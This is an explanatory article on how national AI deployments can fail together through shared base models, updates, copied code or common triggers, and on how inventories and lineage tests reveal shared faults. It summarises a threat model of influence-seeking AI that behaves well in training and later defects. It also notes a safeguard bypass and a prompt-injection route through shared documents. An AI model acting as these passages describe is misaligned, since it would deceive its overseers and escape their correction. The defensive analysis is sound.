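# Correlated failure across isolated national AI deployments

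## What it means for separate AI deployments to fail together

Correlated failure across national AI deployments means that AI systems in two or more countries fail together more often than they would by chance. A deployment is one installation of an AI system, including its model, software, data and operators. Governments run some deployments on their own infrastructure, in a few cases with no outside connection, partly to keep faults in other countries from reaching them. This isolation works well against faults that spread over a network, but it doesn't remove flaws that the systems shared from the start because they were built from the same model or run the same software.

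As of October 2026, there is no known documented case of a fault passing from one national AI system to another. People know about the risk from experiments on models and accidents in other technologies, and much of what else is said about it is inference.

### Agents, national stacks and degrees of isolation

Most of the deployments discussed here are agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The software gives the model a task, the model replies with a request to use a tool (to query a database or file a form, for example), and the software runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. An agent's mistake may therefore change something before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has to get past a reader before it does harm.

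The agent depends on the national stack, meaning the chips, software, models, data and services that a country uses to run its own AI. The inference engine sits above the chips. It loads a model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) and computes the model's outputs. Above it are the model itself, the agent software with its tools and permissions, and the documents and records that the agent looks up. A country can own the data centre and write the agent software but still import most of the layers between them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, also includes data-labelling pipelines, preprocessing code, orchestration libraries and update channels in the chain. It argues that a compromise anywhere in that chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to common-mode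 risk, where one flaw disables several units at once.

Isolation comes in degrees, and the word "sovereign" on a contract does not settle which degree a buyer has.

| Degree of isolation | Remaining links | What it blocks | What still gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud: a cloud service inside the country, under its law | The internet, and often the provider's management network | Storage and processing of data abroad | Network attacks, the provider's updates, the provider's decision to withdraw a model |
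| On-premises: the government runs the servers and holds the weights | The internet or a government network | Remote withdrawal of a model already installed | Network attacks, online updates, outside content |
| One-way gateway: hardware that lets data travel in a single direction | One direction only | All network traffic in the other direction | With an inward gateway, updates and documents |
| Air gap: no network connection to the outside | Disks and other media that people carry | All network traffic, both ways | Whatever is on the media: weights, patches, rule files, documents |

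The first row mostly concerns jurisdiction and the last concerns network connections, and a deployment can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an agent built entirely from foreign parts can run behind a perfect air gap. None of the four degrees depends on where the weights came from.

### A definition

For two deployments, A and B, failures are correlated when

P(A and B fail) > P(A fails) × P(B fails)

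Each P is a probability over some fixed period. The right-hand side is the probability that both systems would fail in that period if their failures were independent. Suppose each fails in one month out of a hundred. Independent systems would then both fail in one month out of 10,000, or about once in 830 years. If half of each system's failures instead came from a fault that strikes both in the same month, both would fail together about once in 200 months, or every 17 years. Neither operator would notice a difference in their own system's failure record.

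Dividing both sides by P(A fails) gives a version of more use to somebody sitting in country B:

P(B fails | A fails) > P(B fails)

The left side is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the inequality holds, news of a failure in A is a reason to worry about B.

The definition is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. First, it depends on the period chosen. A fault that strikes A in March and B in May counts as a joint failure if the period is a year, but not if it is a month. Second, the definition concerns probabilities, but an investigator usually has only a couple of events to judge from. Two failures in one week may be a coincidence, and two systems that have run for years without incident may still share a flaw.

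### Four ways it can happen

A fault is a flaw that can cause a failure, whether or not it has yet done so. A trigger is the input, date or condition that makes a dormant fault cause a failure.

The simplest way for two deployments to fail together is for both to contain the same fault from the start. Suppose two governments take the same base model, a trained model whose weights others use as the starting point for their own, and each trains it further on national data. If a flaw in the base model survives both governments' training, both deployments will have it. They need not fail at the same time, because each fails only when something triggers the flaw.

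An update can also introduce the same fault into both deployments. The timing of the failures then depends on the delivery schedule, because each deployment fails either soon after installing the update or when something first triggers the fault. Operators can remove the fault by going back to the previous version, which would not remove a flaw in the base model.

Propagation occurs when a fault or harmful content passes from one deployment to another. An agent in deployment A might write a report containing text that any model reading it would treat as an instruction, and deployment B's staff might load that report into B's records. Or B's developers might train a model on A's outputs. In either case, the problem starts in A and reaches B by a path that someone could in principle trace.

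Finally, a single outside event can trigger a flaw in each deployment. For example, a manufacturer might change the layout of its equipment notices, or a heatwave might push sensor readings beyond anything in the training data. The two flaws may have different origins, and the models need not share an ancestor.

These partly overlap. Once a faulty update is installed, both deployments contain the same fault, and a flaw from a common base may be triggered in both countries by the same outside event. When investigating, it helps to separate how the flaw got in from what set it off. A common cause is one fault, present in several deployments, that makes each of them fail without any contact between them. The term covers both the flawed base model and the flawed update. Thapa and colleagues instead count shared models, along with data flows and physical coupling, among the surfaces through which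 failures spread across systems. That is reasonable for a survey of everything that can go wrong in a power grid, but it is awkward for an operator, because cutting a link stops failures from spreading but does not remove a common cause.

An air gap directly blocks only one item on this list, propagation over a network. The flaw in the base model is already inside. The update arrives on a disk, which can also carry harmful content or the oddly formatted equipment notice. An air gap does help indirectly, because an attacker who knows the trigger can no longer send it over a network. But warnings and repairs also have to wait for someone to carry them in.

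### Countries A and B

In a hypothetical case used throughout, countries A and B each have an air-gapped agent that schedules maintenance on the national power grid. Each agent reads requests from field crews, checks them against switching records and safety rules, and approves or rejects a work order for each request.

A's model is a derivative of an open base model, meaning that A's contractor downloaded published weights and trained them further on A's maintenance records. For B's model, a regional consortium first trained the same base on the region's languages, and B's grid operator then trained the consortium's model on its own records. Both countries receive monthly updates on disk.

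Then A's agent begins to approve unsafe work orders. In one week it clears three jobs on lines that the switching records still list as live, and a field supervisor catches the third.

B's agent has done nothing wrong so far, and B's operator has to decide whether to keep it running. The problem in A could be linked to B by any of four routes. The base model may have a flaw that reached A directly and B through the consortium. This month's disks may have carried the same faulty patch to both. A and B may exchange documents about a power line that crosses their border, and a document from A may have carried the problem to B, or one from B may have caused it in A. Or a supplier's new form may have confused A's agent and now be waiting in B's queue. A's contractor may instead have made a mistake in A's own training, in which case B is not at risk. The models' lineage narrows the possibilities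 a little, because a flaw introduced by the consortium would be in B's model but not in A's and so could not by itself explain the problem in A.

The scenario is a plausible use of AI. Thapa and colleagues describe their own hypothetical, in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's assistant for incident triage and maintenance planning. An attacker tampers with a model update, a retrieval source or a documentation channel further up the supply chain. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally sound, and a tired operator accepts it. They trace the consequences from one operator to neighbouring systems, but they leave out the possibility that matters to B, which is that the same vendor may have a second customer across the border.

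### Losing access to a model

A different kind of simultaneous failure, easily confused with the one above, happened in June 2026. On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern.

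The order did not mention American users, but it took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

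By the definition above, this was a purely correlated failure, since any two services that depended on Fable 5, in any two countries, lost it on the same evening. But the weights on Anthropic's servers did not change. The dispute concerned a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said its own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Nobody suggested that the model had started giving its ordinary users wrong answers.

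Locally held weights protect a government against this sort of event. The order would not have affected A and B, at least until they wanted a newer version. But local weights do not protect against a shared fault, and they can make it last longer. When Anthropic wanted to close the gap that Amazon had found, it trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) and put it in front of the model for all users at once. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. A country with its own copy on its own machines has to learn that a fix exists, obtain it, check it and install it. For A and B, that can take until next month's disk arrives.

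### Where the idea comes from

Before modern AI, computer scientists borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one blight can destroy a field planted with a single variety. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thought that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use it in computing, at a workshop in Boston in 1997.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the idea famous. The report is about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate it cites made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its argument depends on the difference between replication and diversification. Replication means keeping spare copies, which works well against random faults because another machine can take over when one breaks. Diversification means keeping different kinds of machine. Only diversification helps against an attack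 that can reach every copy, because the spares have the same vulnerability. According to the report, the Nimda and Slammer worms spread so fast because they needed very little guesswork about the next computer.

The publisher was a trade association that had been urging regulators to act against Microsoft for years, though it stated that Geer and colleagues had reached their conclusions independently. The reasoning about spares holds regardless of who published it. Applying the paper to national AI takes some care, because the cascades they feared spread across a network, and an air gap stops those. They separately advised identifying unique and indispensable systems and concentrating skilled protection around them. Air-gapping a grid agent follows that advice, but it protects only the perimeter, so two countries can both do it very well and still have the same flaw in their systems.

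The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea a much darker turn. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a point at which society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machine learning tries out a vast number of policies (ways of behaving) and keeps those that score well in training.
2. Some policies may aim at influence for its own sake. They score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.
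3. Such policies are hard to weed out. Favouring systems that seem well-behaved rewards seeming well-behaved.
4. For a long time the systems make themselves useful. Occasional failures occur, but if people deal promptly with the small ones, there may be no medium-sized failure to serve as a warning.
5. Dependence on automation grows until recovery from a widespread failure is impossible. The incentives of influence-seeking systems then change, and they stop behaving as intended.
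6. The break probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance grows, and more systems find themselves in conditions unlike their training and fail in turn. Frightened people make it worse.
7. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems are still there, and may be too sophisticated to remove.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, and Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such policies. He worried that it might happen often because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also noted that training modifies policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be useful. On balance he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. One reader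 objected that AI could go wrong in too many separate ways for any one scenario to account for most of the probability. Christiano replied that he was describing only what follows if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend.

The sixth step is the most interesting one for separate deployments because it doesn't depend on the second. Systems with no aims of their own still fail outside the conditions of their training, and Christiano noted that many things besides machine learning break under such conditions. A storm that crosses a border can expose A's agent and B's agent to conditions they can't handle on the same night. The influence-seeking version also requires each system to have the same disposition and to recognise the moment to act, which a system behind an air gap would have to do from whatever its operators feed it. This is a 2019 argument about mechanisms,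 not evidence that such a failure will happen, and Christiano said that any precise picture of catastrophe was bound to be unlikely.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a disaster. In its mathematical model, firms choose among the same job applicants, and each can use either its own judgement or a common algorithm that is more accurate. Every firm can be right to adopt the algorithm, yet the firms together can end up with worse hires because they now make the same mistakes about the same people. The result concerns hiring, but governments seem to face a similar incentive, since picking the strongest open base model is a sensible choice for each of them even when its neighbour picks the same one.

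Official attention has been uneven. The first International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments in January 2025, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that if many critical sectors rely on a few general-purpose systems, one bug could disrupt all those sectors at once. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks has two sections, on labour markets and human autonomy, and no longer has one on single points of failure.

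Researchers have also used the idea in safety engineering and law. Dung and Mai (2025) apply it within a single system, arguing that several layers of protection against a misbehaving AI are much less useful if they tend to fail under the same conditions. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one widely used model, which they call a monoculture effect, from the synchronised failure of several models with similar training data or architectures. A and B fall between these two categories because their models are different but share a common ancestor.

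Hacker and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They argue that such a threshold may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure. One example could be a maintenance scheduler in a grid control room, built on a small open model.

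## Listing what national deployments share

A dependency list is an inventory of the parts a deployment relies on and where each came from. Operators usually make one to keep their own system patched. Comparing two countries' lists also shows, before either system fails, which faults both could contain.

### How to draw up the list

The operator starts the list from the running machine, because contracts and architecture diagrams describe what someone meant to install and tend to name products rather than files. For every part, the operator records the exact version and a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, which changes if any part of the file changes.

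A model's name doesn't identify exactly which file a ministry is running. Qwen3-32B is an open model with about 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Nvidia distributes its own quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Two ministries could both list "Qwen3-32B" in their inventories while running different files from different companies. A fault introduced by Nvidia's quantising would then affect only one of them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that groups who quantise, retrain and repackage other people's models now form a separate layer between developers and users.

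Next, the operator traces each part back to its source. A model may be built on a parent model, which may have its own parent, so the operator continues until they reach a model trained from scratch or run out of evidence. The operator then compares the result with the other country's list and marks each layer as the same, related (different parts with some common origin), unrelated or unknown. During an incident, it is safest to treat "unknown" as shared.

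| Layer | What to record | Who holds the information | What a shared fault could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and drivers (the software through which a computer uses its chips) | Chip model, firmware and driver versions, data-centre design | Data-centre operator, chip maker | Crashes or slightly wrong arithmetic after the same driver release, whatever model is running |
| Inference engine | Version, settings, local changes, origin of any copied files | Whoever installed the model; the engine's public source code | The same cut-off or garbled outputs, or the same security hole, with unrelated models |
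| Agent framework and tool protocol (the format in which the model's requests reach its tools) | Versions, list of tools, permissions, standing instructions to the model | The contractor that built the agent | The model asks for the right record and both agents receive a wrong or empty one |
| Base weights | File hash, parent model, all earlier ancestors, any merging of models | Developers at each stage | The same wrong answer to the same unusual input, even with the tools switched off |
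| Training and synthetic data | Datasets and their dates; which model wrote any synthetic (machine-written) data | Developers at each stage, who may not disclose it | The same false belief in models with different bases |
| Safety filters and tests | Versions of filters and rules, test sets, who ran the tests | The safety team, the test's publisher | Both filters pass the same dangerous order |
| Update source | Who builds and signs each package, and who else receives it | The supplier, the staff who load the disks | Both systems begin to fail soon after installing the same package |
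| Supplier's staff | Which people and firms trained or configured the system, and their other customers | Contracts and project records | The same mistaken setting in two systems with no file in common |

The last row is easy to leave out. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that policy discussions often neglect the human side of sovereign AI, such as talent and governance. An engineer who sets up systems in two countries can make the same mistake in both, and comparing the systems' files component by component won't explain why they share it.

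Tests are on the list although a shared test set doesn't introduce faults. If both governments relied on the same test set, two passes are not much better evidence than one.

### How much governments share

*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Four-fifths of the projects launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure, such as data centres and access to computing power.

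Nvidia dominates this layer. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found 25 countries where the company had led or supported the building of an "AI factory". An AI factory is a ready-designed computing site that comes with the chips, networking and software already chosen.

Indonesia's newest platform is of this type. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026), the telecoms company Indosat will open about 200 megawatts of capacity in the first half of 2027, following an Nvidia reference design that covers computing, networking, power, cooling and operations. The lead investor, the Qatari company Ooredoo, also works with Nvidia on AI factories in the Middle East, Meinhardt and colleagues report. A mistake in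 the design could therefore turn up in data centres thousands of kilometres apart. Only the operators know whether any two of these data centres run the same driver release.

Air-gapped systems can share parts in the same way. Meinhardt and colleagues divide the sovereign clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into ordinary clouds with extra controls, clouds run by a separate local entity, and disconnected clouds managed on site by local staff with security clearances. The companies sell the disconnected kind as a product too, so two governments with no connection to each other may have bought the same software. Many of these installations are classified and the brief does not map them, so the deployments most like A's and B's are the hardest to find in public data.

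More broadly, the brief finds that sellers use "sovereign" mainly to describe where a system runs and under whose law, and much less to describe where its parts came from. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's four co-authors consults for Google. The funding isn't much of a reason to doubt the finding, because the finding is awkward for all four companies.

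Two counts of base models have different leaders. CNAS found that most national model projects with a disclosed base are fine-tuned versions of foreign open models. Three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, with France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second, while Alibaba's Qwen appears in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face. In February 2026, 69% of all new derivatives of these models came from Qwen and 11% from Llama.

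Both can be right. CNAS counts every government project since 2023, and Llama was the usual choice for part of that time (its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024). Lambert and Brand's figure covers one month of uploads by anyone. A government picking a base model now faces the newer market, though a ministry worried about Chinese software won't choose the way a hobbyist does.

If two developers picked models independently at the February rates, they would pick the same family about half the time, since the chance of both choosing the most common one is 0.69², or 0.48. They would share weights less often, because a family can contain many models. The Qwen3 family alone has 66, and a flaw in one may not be in the others.

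The counts also have gaps. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model, but Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators because the site's records often lacked such information. A government that downloads a model once and copies it to air-gapped machines adds only one download to the figures.

### From Qwen to Singapore, and on to Indonesia?

The national models of Singapore and Indonesia show how easily a record of a model's lineage can be wrong. AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. One of them, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, is built on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It was then trained on over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion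 model*. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported that Singapore had moved SEA-LION off Meta's model family. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes Indonesia's Sahabat-AI as built on SEA-LION.

Put these reports together and Sahabat-AI seems to descend from Qwen. None of its releases is known to.

Sahabat-AI, which the Indonesian technology company GoTo started with Indosat, first came out in two sizes. The model card (the developer's published description) for GoTo's *Llama3 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1* shows that the smaller model continues the training of SEA-LION v2.1, which came from Meta's Llama 3. The larger, GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*, continues the training of a SEA-LION v3 version based on Google's Gemma 2. The files in GoTo's *Sahabat-AI V1* collection date from November 2024, five months before Alibaba released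 Qwen3, so neither model can descend from Qwen3.

The second release's parent model is harder to identify. The card for GoTo's *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT* lists the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and licence of Llama 3.1, but no parent. AI Singapore, which helped develop the model, has one of the same size under the same licence, *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*. It is a plausible parent, but this is only a guess. GoTo used Google's Gemma 3 for its newest Indonesian model, released in October 2026 with 27 billion weights, according to The Business Times' *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*.

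An investigator who relied on the news reports would search Sahabat-AI for a Qwen flaw and might miss one inherited from Llama or Gemma. SEA-LION's version number wouldn't identify the base model either, since AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection contains models based on Qwen, on Gemma and on Switzerland's Apertus.

A model can also have more than one ancestor. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* was made by training Qwen3.6-27B to imitate a much larger Qwen3.5 model, a technique called distillation, and also by merging models. An inventory that records only one base model would omit the larger Qwen. The model card warns that AI Singapore has not aligned the model for safety and that this work is left to whoever deploys it. If two governments each assumed that an earlier developer had done it, both would deploy the model without safety alignment.

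The Singaporean and Indonesian models share training data and a benchmark as well as weights. According to GoTo's model card, about 55% of the added training text for the smaller model in the first release came from SEA-LION's Indonesian collection, and about 40% came from Dolma, a large open dataset. The developers tested the model on SEA-HELM, which AI Singapore also uses for SEA-LION. The card lists 38 developers, 28 of them at AI Singapore.

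It is less clear how much Alibaba's staff worked on Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. Computer Weekly credits the additional training to AI Singapore. TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud gave technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and handled evaluation. Filling in the last row of the list would require asking the two organizations.

SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, built its A.X 4.0 model on Qwen 2.5. A.X 4.0 and Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 are therefore both based on Alibaba's Qwen models, but on different generations. Both national models could have inherited a flaw in data that Alibaba used for both generations, but they probably don't share a flaw that arose in a single training run. A list entry of "built on Qwen" is not specific enough to distinguish these cases.

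### Models trained from scratch

A government can avoid inheriting flaws from another model's weights by training its own model from scratch. CNAS estimates that such models make up about 40% of national model projects, the highest share so far, and attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign providers. These models lag well behind the best systems, though some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better at the task than one of Meta's Llama models.

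South Korea requires models in its national project to be trained from scratch. The government chose five teams, and LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remained after a first evaluation in January 2026. Critics had disputed whether Upstage's model and that of Naver, which dropped out, met the requirement. SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, shares a brand with A.X 4.0 but, unlike A.X 4.0, is supposed to share no weights with Qwen. This is another reason to list files rather than model names.

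These models still have much in common with others in their hardware, inference software and training data. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips. Malaysia's ILMU, which Fulcrum describes as the only model in Southeast Asia trained from scratch, runs in a data centre developed in partnership with Nvidia. Most open models, whatever their origin, run on a few open-source inference engines, such as vLLM and SGLang. The training data for a from-scratch model usually includes a lot of public web text.

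Overlap in training data is the hardest kind to check. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Outsiders can look for overlaps with Apertus because its developers have documented their data, but for most models the overlap has to be listed as "unknown".

Other developers can build on a model that was itself trained from scratch. AI Singapore has already made a SEA-LION model from Apertus, the Swiss model, and Ticino has its own version of Apertus. A flaw in Apertus could now also appear in Singapore.

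Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, advise governments to diversify their software vendors, chips, technical experts and energy suppliers whether they buy or build. The paper draws on work on SEA-LION and Apertus. Diversifying protects a country against the loss of any one supplier, but two countries can each diversify across the same three suppliers and so share all of them. Somebody has to compare the countries' supplier lists to find this overlap.

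### Bills of materials and copied code

Software companies already keep similar lists, called software bills of materials. These are machine-readable files that name a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX has had fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0 (2024), and can record that a model was derived from another or trained on a given dataset. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 (2023), and has a "pedigree" section that records what a component was derived from. A program can compare two such files in seconds.

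The files contain only what somebody declared. A developer can hide a model's parent by leaving it out of the bill, although tests on the model may reveal some undeclared ancestry. Undisclosed training data will also be missing. Neither format does much to show that the same consultant configured two systems.

Copied code causes a less obvious gap. Tools that generate bills of materials mostly read the list of packages a program installs. If a programmer pastes part of another project's source file into their own, the other project isn't on that list.

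In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that one insecure pattern had spread through several inference engines. It had first found the pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for AI applications. The software received messages over a network connection and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run commands hidden in the data, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the machine. Meta fixed this in 2024. Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. A comment in SGLang's code listed vLLM as the source.

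A comparison of package lists could have marked vLLM and SGLang as unrelated, because package lists don't show copied code. Copying also delays repairs, because a fix in the original project doesn't reach the copies until somebody notices them.

This security hole matters less behind an air gap, since an attacker would first have to get onto the internal network. But copying code can also spread ordinary mistakes, which can cause failures without an attacker. If the copied lines parse a date format incorrectly, both engines will too.

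An operator can look for copied code by searching for comments such as "adapted from" and running tools that compare two code bases for similar passages. When one engine's developers publish a security notice, it is worth checking the other engines for the affected lines. SPDX has an entry type for a snippet copied into a file from elsewhere, but it helps only if someone knows about the copying and records it.

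### The completed list for A and B

For the two grid agents, the finished list might look like this. The details are as hypothetical as the case.

| Layer | Country A | Country B | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and drivers | One maker's chips, current driver | Same maker's chips, last year's driver | Related |
| Inference engine | Engine E | Engine F, with some files copied from E | Related |
| Agent framework and tool protocol | Contractor's own framework; an open-source protocol library | Open-source framework; same library, same version | Frameworks unrelated, library the same |
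| Base weights | Open base model, then the contractor's training | Same base model, then the consortium's training, then the grid operator's | Related |
| Training and synthetic data | A's maintenance records; practice work orders from a model that the contractor hasn't named | Regional text; B's maintenance records; practice work orders from a named model | Unknown |
| Safety filters and tests | Contractor's filter; public test set T | Consortium's filter; public test set T | Filters unrelated, tests the same |
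| Update source | Monthly disk from the contractor, including the library's patches | Monthly disk from the grid operator, including the library's patches | Same for the library |
| Supplier's staff | Contractor's engineers | Consortium's and grid operator's engineers | Unrelated, as far as the contracts show |

The list can help B's operator decide what to check first, though it doesn't explain why A's agent approved work on live lines. The first thing to check is the protocol library, which is the same in both countries and carries the switching records to the model. If the library drops or garbles the word "live", B has the problem too, and B's engineers can check this in an afternoon by passing some records through their own copy. Next, they can test the base model by giving B's model the three work orders that A's agent cleared, with the switching records clearly visible, and seeing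 whether it rejects them. To resolve the "unknown" in the data row, B's operator would need to call A's contractor.

A's and B's agents both did well on test set T before they went into service, so that result, which B's operator may also want to cite, doesn't distinguish B's agent from A's.

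## Checking whether two models share an ancestor and its faults

B's operator marked the base weights as "related" because the paperwork for both models lists the same open base. Paperwork can be wrong, and during an incident it may be missing. Researchers have developed tests that check for a common ancestor by examining the models themselves. The tests differ mainly in how much access to the models they need.

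| Test | Access needed | What it can establish | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' weight files, or summary numbers computed from them | Whether two models started from the same trained weights | Anything a model learned from another model's answers |
| Comparing likelihoods | The probability each model gives to a supplied answer, and examples of the training tasks | Which model in a known family is the parent of which | Merged models, and training tasks that nobody listed |
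| Comparing outputs | Permission to send prompts and read the answers | Whether two models behave more alike than unrelated models do | Which model came first, and why they are alike |

Even if models A and B share an ancestor, B may not have A's fault, because further training can remove a fault from one descendant and leave it in another. The operator therefore also has to test B for the fault.

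### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of data, usually changes a model's weights only a little. A derivative's weights therefore stay recognisably close to its parent's. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, based a test on this, which they call spectral fingerprinting. It uses the matrices (grids of weights) in each layer of a language model:

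1. In every layer, take the seven main matrices. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, and three to the feed-forward part that follows it.
2. Compute the overall size of each matrix by squaring every weight in it, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The sum of squares also equals the sum of the matrix's squared singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in each direction, hence "spectral".
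3. List the sizes from the first layer to the last. This gives seven curves per model, one for each kind of matrix.
4. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter curves to the same length.
5. Correlate each curve with the other model's matching curve and average the seven results. A score of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together exactly.

The 27 pairs of unrelated models averaged 0.311, and the 10 pairs of different-sized models from the same series averaged 0.650. All 20 pairs that shared a base scored at least 0.997, and every other pair scored 0.930 or lower. Any cut-off between those two values would have separated the shared-base pairs from the rest without error.

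The paper's "over 110" pairs provide less evidence than that many independent pairs would, because half are copies of the other half with slight random noise added to the weights. The 20 shared-base pairs come from only six base models. Even if all 20 were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

Lower scores are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.622, while two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.451. When a random same-series pair is compared with a random unrelated pair, the method gives the higher score to the same-series pair 85% of the time. Noise can also hide the relationship between models of different sizes, and it reduced the score for two Gemma models from 0.617 to 0.029. Pairs drawn from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored between 0.310 and 0.588, so the test would probably not settle how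 closely SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 and Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 are related.

For a shared base, though, the signal is robust. The score against the original base stayed at 1.000 when Chen and colleagues compressed a model to 4-bit weights, when they deleted up to 30% of a model's weights, and when they merged two derivatives. Their second measure compares the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, to estimate how far a derivative has moved from its base. It was 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after 52,000. But compression to 4 bits alone lowered it to 0.357, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model has had much new training.

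A and B could run the main test without showing each other their weights. The fingerprint of a 32-layer model is 7 × 32 = 224 numbers, which would fit on a sheet of paper. The base is public, so each country can also compare its own model with it. B would still have to trust that A took its numbers from the model that is actually running.

### Reconstructing the family tree from likelihoods

Some suppliers let outsiders run a model but won't release its weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, instead give a model a question with a ready-made answer and record the probability it assigns to that answer. Training a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's answers, and a child model inherits most of the increase from its parent.

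The tester needs a set of models, a list of the tasks that any of them may have trained on, and some examples of each task (100 in the experiments). For every ordered pair of models, a candidate parent and a candidate child, the tester then computes how much better or worse the child does on each task. The pattern depends on how the two are related:

- If the candidate is the true parent, the child is clearly better on one task, the one it was last trained on, and about equal on the rest.
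- If the candidate is a grandparent or earlier ancestor, the child is better on two or more tasks.
- If the candidate is really a descendant, the supposed child is worse on at least one task.
- If the two are on separate branches, the child is better on some tasks and worse on others.

A single score captures the first pattern:

score = largest gain − the greater of (second-largest gain, largest loss)

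The score is high only when there is one large gain and little other change. A standard algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees, each with seven or nine models, from three base models. The method found the right parent for 74% of the models when they used the actual training examples, and for 56% when they used fresh examples of the same tasks. Calling every model a direct child of the base would have been right 32% of the time. On trees grown from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the method with fresh examples got only 23% right, worse than that guess.

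The main version of the test also assumes that the tester knows the original base and has every intermediate model. It works out how the models in a known family descend from one another, but doesn't establish that two models share a family. It doesn't cover merged models.

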